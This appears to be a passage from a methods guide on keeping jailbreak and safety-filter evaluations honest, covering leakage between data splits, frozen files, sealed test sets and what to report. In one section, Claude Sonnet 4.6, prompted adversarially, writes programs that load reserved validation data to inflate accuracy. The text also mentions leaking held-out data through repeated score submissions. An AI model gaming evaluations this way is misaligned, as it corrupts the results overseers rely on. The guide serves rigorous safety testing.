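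Shire and Kim's overlap table relies on exact matching, which can miss a lot of overlap. The table lists a set of 1,998 reformatted prompts as separate from all other parts of the benchmark. But Shire and Kim built the harmless half of that set from 333 prompts in another test set, reformatting each in three ways, such as by wrapping it in a data record, so that it no longer matched the original exactly. Nothing leaked into training, since both sets are for evaluation, but the false-positive rates on the two sets are not independent, and the 999 harmless prompts contain only 333 different texts.

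The same weakness affects the comparison with the training data. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the harmless training prompts that came from public collections, so exact matching cannot show whether any of their originals are in a test set. At most 208 of the 872 harmless test prompts that Shire and Kim took from public collections could be affected, because the other 664 come from a collection they did not use for training. Any overlap would probably make the detectors look better, so it does not weaken Shire and Kim's main finding that the detector that did best in ordinary tests wrongly flagged about 31% of these prompts.

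A search for overlap can also find none when the splits share a source. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) built SafeWebWorld, a benchmark of 34,000 records about whether a web agent should carry out an action, ask first or refuse. They assigned related scenarios to the same split, then audited the training, development and test splits and found no exact or semantic overlap between any two. Simple probes could still predict the correct decision from single words or from the template family. Every dataset in the test split also supplied training records, and one synthetic source makes up just over half of both the training and test splits. The audit supports a confidence interval for new scenarios from these sources, but a claim about other sources would need a test on a source left out of training.

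When the search finds a pair of twins before tuning begins, the team should delete the tuning copy. Common types of attack have the most twins, so deleting the evaluation copies would make the evaluation split less typical of its source. If tuning is already over, deleting the tuning copy no longer helps, so the team has to delete the evaluation copy and report the total number deleted.

### Written roles and frozen files

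Hu and colleagues publish a table showing whether they fitted parameters on each split and what else they used it for. They fitted parameters on the training split, chose settings on the development split, and used the test split for neither. Such a table is easy to write and gives readers something to check.

Shire and Kim illustrate why the table should come before the work. They state that they used their validation split only to choose each detector's threshold, but they also used it to select the best saved version of each neural detector, so it was both tuning and calibration data. The harm was probably slight, because training lasted only two or three passes through the data and the reported scores come from other splits. But a false-positive rate measured on that validation split would be too favourable.

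Before the final run, the team should freeze everything that can change the score: the 400 prompts, the system prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, any filter and its threshold, the grader and its instructions, and the analysis code. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, reveals later changes because changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. Shire and Kim publish a SHA-256 hash (a standard type) for each of their files, so anyone can check whether a later result uses the same splits.

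A hash does not show when the team froze a file or whether anyone had read it. Publishing the hash before the run shows that the file was frozen by then. The team should publish one hash for the whole file, because separate hashes for each prompt would let anyone who already has a prompt confirm that it is in the set. Meiklejohn also warns that an automated check can pass despite contamination. In the song project, a check found that a recorded value matched a recalculated one, but only because both came from the same contaminated computation.

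The frozen analysis should include the statistical test. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a framework for AI systems that propose and test hypotheses on their own. A fixed program runs the test, and the model cannot replace it. The original program used a t-test that treated overlapping cross-validation folds as independent. On simulated data with no real effect, its false positive rate was 37%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. The permutation test that replaced it had a false positive rate of 4.9%.

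The plan also has to include a rule for counting failed runs, because a team that picks the rule after seeing the results is also picking its attack success rate. Jeon and colleagues removed 1,901 of 44,800 attempts (4.2%) because the model call had failed, whereas Hu and colleagues kept malformed answers in the total. Suppose 17 of the safety team's 400 calls fail, and 40 of the other 383 answers are harmful. The attack success rate is 10.4% if the failed calls are excluded, 10.0% if they count as harmless, and just over 14% if they count as harmful.

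### One run, one record

A rehearsal on tuning prompts will catch most crashes and formatting errors. After that, the team runs the frozen system once on the evaluation split and records who started the run, when they started it, which version they used, and what they saw.

Using the test split only once means testing a single version, as well as running the test a single time. Dherin and colleagues tested 97 candidate versions of their safety instruction on the test split, and seem to have identified the strongest ones by their test results. Their confidence intervals cover only noise in the answers, so they don't account for that selection. If they had picked one candidate using the earlier split, its test score would not have needed adjusting for selection.

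After the run, the 400 prompts count as tuning data for every later version of that chatbot. Meiklejohn limits this rule to the claim and the line of development that the result influenced, so the team could still use the prompts to study an unrelated question. Starting a new code branch or asking a different AI agent to repeat the test doesn't make them fresh again.

### Instructions and barriers

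All these rules work only if people and programs follow them. The alternative is to make a breach impossible, for instance by removing the evaluation file from the computer used for tuning.

Sargsyan tested the difference with code written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. The model had to write a program that trains a classifier on one part of a dataset, with a second part reserved for validation. An honest prompt gave ordinary instructions, while an adversarial prompt rewarded only high validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation or test data it could find. Both prompts gave the validation file's exact location.

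Sargsyan then ran each program twice, first with the file in its usual place and then in a Linux namespace, a restricted view of the computer in which the data folder contained only the training part. Any helper program it started had the same view. Sargsyan traced requests to the operating system and counted a leak whenever the program or a helper successfully opened the file, so the result did not depend on the program's own reports.

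| Dataset and prompt | Programs | Tried to open the file | Succeeded without isolation | Succeeded with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, honest | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Private synthetic data, adversarial | 49 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Public wine data, honest | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public wine data, adversarial | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

(One of the original 50 adversarial programs for the synthetic data did not compile, and Sargsyan excluded it.)

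Sargsyan describes the unprotected condition as one where the only defence is an instruction not to cheat, but the adversarial prompt told the model to load the data. The 100% therefore does not measure how often a model cheats against instructions. The experiment does show that nothing else in that condition prevented the model from loading the data.

The zeros also rest on different kinds of evidence. Under the honest prompt, none of 100 programs tried to open the file, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. Even at a rate of 1%, an agent that writes 100 programs has a 63% chance of opening the file at least once. Under isolation, the file is not there, so the result does not depend on the model's behaviour, and those runs mainly check that Sargsyan set up the barrier correctly.

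Isolating evaluation data protects them only if they exist nowhere else. The wine data come with a widely used Python library, so a program can load them without opening the hidden file. Sargsyan searched the generated code for this and found no case, perhaps because opening the file was easier. A safety team has the same problem if its evaluation prompts come from a public benchmark, since those prompts may also be in an installed package, on the web or in the model's training data.

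Scores can also leak information about held-out data, even when the data itself is hidden. In Sargsyan's framework, the model proposes each hypothesis after seeing the last result, so each hypothesis gets its own validation data, fixed in advance. This leaves less data for each test. If the safety team divided its 400 prompts among five successive versions, each would have 80, and the interval around 10% would extend 6.6 points in each direction. In Sargsyan's trial on the wine data, none of five proposed improvements reached significance, although Sargsyan says that one of them does help. With about 720 held-out items per hypothesis in a larger synthetic dataset, the framework detected all three real improvements and did not flag either of the two changes that had no effect.

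Sargsyan's isolation component exists, but the released system does not yet call it. The trials on proposed improvements relied instead on a program that simply passed the model's code the right data.

A small team can ask a colleague outside the project to keep the 400 prompts under a separate account. The team gives that colleague a frozen system, and a script returns the number of harmful answers but not the prompts that caused them.

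### Sets that an outside party keeps

A reader who does not trust the team may not trust its colleague either. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* compares three arrangements that differ in what a system's developer can see. In the first, the developer has both the test items and the correct answers, and outsiders have little reason to believe the score. In the second, common in public competitions, the developer sees the items but not the answers. In the third, an independent party keeps both and never releases them, even after the evaluation. This arrangement gives users the most reason to trust the result, but developers have less confidence in it because they can't see what the test contains.

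The second arrangement does little for a jailbreak test. Every prompt in the set is harmful, and the developer knows that the chatbot should refuse, so there is no answer to hide and the prompts themselves have to stay secret.

Test prompts are harder to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the outside party must send them there and the developer could store them. The outside party can ask for a contract that forbids storage, or run the model on its own computers if the developer agrees. Otherwise, it should treat the prompts as exposed after the first test.

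Submitters can also learn about secret items from their scores. Most operators limit submissions, but the limits are hard to enforce. The same chapter quotes the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest in analysing dental scans, who counted only each team's latest submission. They later found several accounts with identical scores on many test cases, which independently trained models would not produce. They concluded that the accounts probably belonged to one group and removed the duplicates from the final ranking. A per-team limit also does not cap the total number of submissions across teams, which is how about 10,000 scores could be reported on a private set of 100 ARC Prize tasks.

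A published benchmark can keep a team's final test separate from its own tuning. Jeon and colleagues took their final test items from JailbreakBench and from a demonstration set of AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, and used them only after they had settled on a model. The underlying language models could still have been trained on the same prompts, or other collections in the training data could have contained copies. The text search is still necessary because excluding a benchmark by name doesn't remove copies of its items from other collections.

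Official practice is moving in the same direction. NIST uses closed datasets, and the government AI institutes call for a log of every iteration. The institutes' guidance does not cover safeguard testing, so a team that measures jailbreak resistance has to keep such a log on its own initiative.

### Faulty items, new attacks and small samples

One objection to sealed sets is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. Shire and Kim's audit of their harmless prompts gives an idea of how common such mistakes are. One of them reviewed 200 prompts and judged 3 to be not clearly harmless. A second, independent reviewer agreed on 199 of the 200. Shire and Kim report the single disagreement as an error rate of 0.5%, but it measures how consistent the reviewers are. The 3 doubtful labels are 1.5% of the sample, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.5% to 4.3%.

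Errors of that size hardly matter when a detector flags 31% of harmless prompts, but they matter a lot for a filter with a true false-positive rate of 1%. If 1.5% of the "harmless" prompts are really attacks and the filter catches them, its measured rate is about 2.5%.

The remedy is for people who took no part in the tuning to review the items before the freeze. For SafeWebWorld, one person checked all 3,000 test records against a fixed list of criteria. A second reviewer would have made it possible to estimate how many errors the first one missed. The operator can also publish a set when retiring it, so that outsiders can find errors and recalculate old scores.

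Sealed sets also go out of date, because attackers invent new methods. An old score is still valid for the period and source it describes, but it becomes less informative about current attacks. Meiklejohn deals with this by continuing to collect data, testing each frozen version on concerts that take place afterwards. A safety team could have its testers write new prompts every few months, use them for one final run, and then move them to tuning. It should also run the previous version on the new prompts. If it instead compares the new version's score on 400 new prompts with the old version's score on 400 old ones, the difference has a margin of error of about 4 points even when the two sets are equally hard. When they aren't, the change in difficulty would look like a change in the chatbot.

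Small teams object that they cannot learn from sealed prompts. Dherin and colleagues had only 100 pairs of requests per split, but their third split was still useful. Of 65 versions with a readable suffix that had improved on the original instruction in both attack success and over-refusal, only 31 did so again on the test pairs. Some of the other 34 may have failed through bad luck on a small test, but without that test the researchers could have reported any of the 65 as an improvement.

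If a team doesn't have enough data for three splits, it should drop the separate calibration split first. It can set thresholds by cross-fitting within the tuning data and keep the evaluation split intact. With 100 independent sealed prompts and 10 harmful answers, the exact 95% interval is about 4.9% to 17.6%, which supports a claim of "below 20%". If the team needs a tighter claim and has no more prompts, it must use one of the corrections for data used in both tuning and evaluation.

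### Deciding hard cases

The team should write down in advance how it will handle problems discovered only after the final run, because by then everyone knows the score and has an interest in how those problems are resolved.

If a team finds a scoring bug after the run, such as a script that misreads the grader's verdicts, it can fix the bug, rescore the stored answers and publish both scores. If the bug is in the chatbot, the corrected chatbot is a new system and must be tested on new prompts. The team can publish the old score for the faulty version, or wait until it has tested the corrected one. It should search for bugs just as hard when the score is good, because checking only disappointing results gives it a second chance whenever it gets an unlucky score.

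If the team finds a mislabelled item, someone who does not know how the chatbot answered should review all the items, and the team should remove every faulty one. Suppose the grader marked 40 of the chatbot's 400 answers as harmful, and 20 of the 400 prompts turn out to be harmless, including 2 that received harmful answers. Removing all 20 leaves 38 harmful answers out of 380, or 10.0%. If the team reviews only the 40 harmful answers, it will find only those 2 prompts and report 38 out of 398, or 9.5%. This bias grows with the share of faulty prompts.

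Dherin and colleagues balanced their three splits by harm category and by how difficult the requests were for the model, so they needed baseline results on the future test requests before optimisation began. This is acceptable if the baseline system already exists, a program assigns the items by a written rule, and nobody who tunes sees results for individual evaluation items. The test requests then have no influence on the new instruction. If anything, the usual confidence interval is slightly too wide, because balancing removes some of the random variation in how items are assigned. Balancing also makes the baseline rates similar across the three splits, so that similarity doesn't show that the splits are alike in other ways. Redrawing the splits after seeing how a tuned version performs would be leakage.

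### What to report

A reader can widen an interval to allow for related prompts if the authors report the number of groups, and can correct for selection if they report the number of versions. A reader can't work out either number from the score. The table lists the information a reader needs, with example entries for the safety team, assuming its 400 prompts were 100 requests worded four ways each.

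| What to state | The safety team's entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Attack success rate of the frozen chatbot on new requests from testers like those in the exercise |
| Items and groups | 400 prompts from 100 requests, with all wordings of a request in one split |
| Result | 10%, with a 95% interval of 5.4% to 14.6%, calculated across requests |
| Use of each split | 600 prompts for writing the system prompt; 400 for the final score only |
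| Duplicate search | Exact matches, then the 200 most similar pairs read by a colleague; 3 tuning prompts deleted before tuning |
| Access | A colleague outside the team held the file, and the team received only the total |
| Versions scored on the evaluation split | One, chosen on the tuning split |
| Freeze | Hash of prompts, system and analysis code published two days before the run; no changes since |
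| Failures and exclusions | 3 failed calls, counted as harmful; no prompts removed |
| Grading | Two people labelled every answer and settled disagreements before seeing the total |
| Earlier exposure | Prompts never published; sent once to the model provider's servers |
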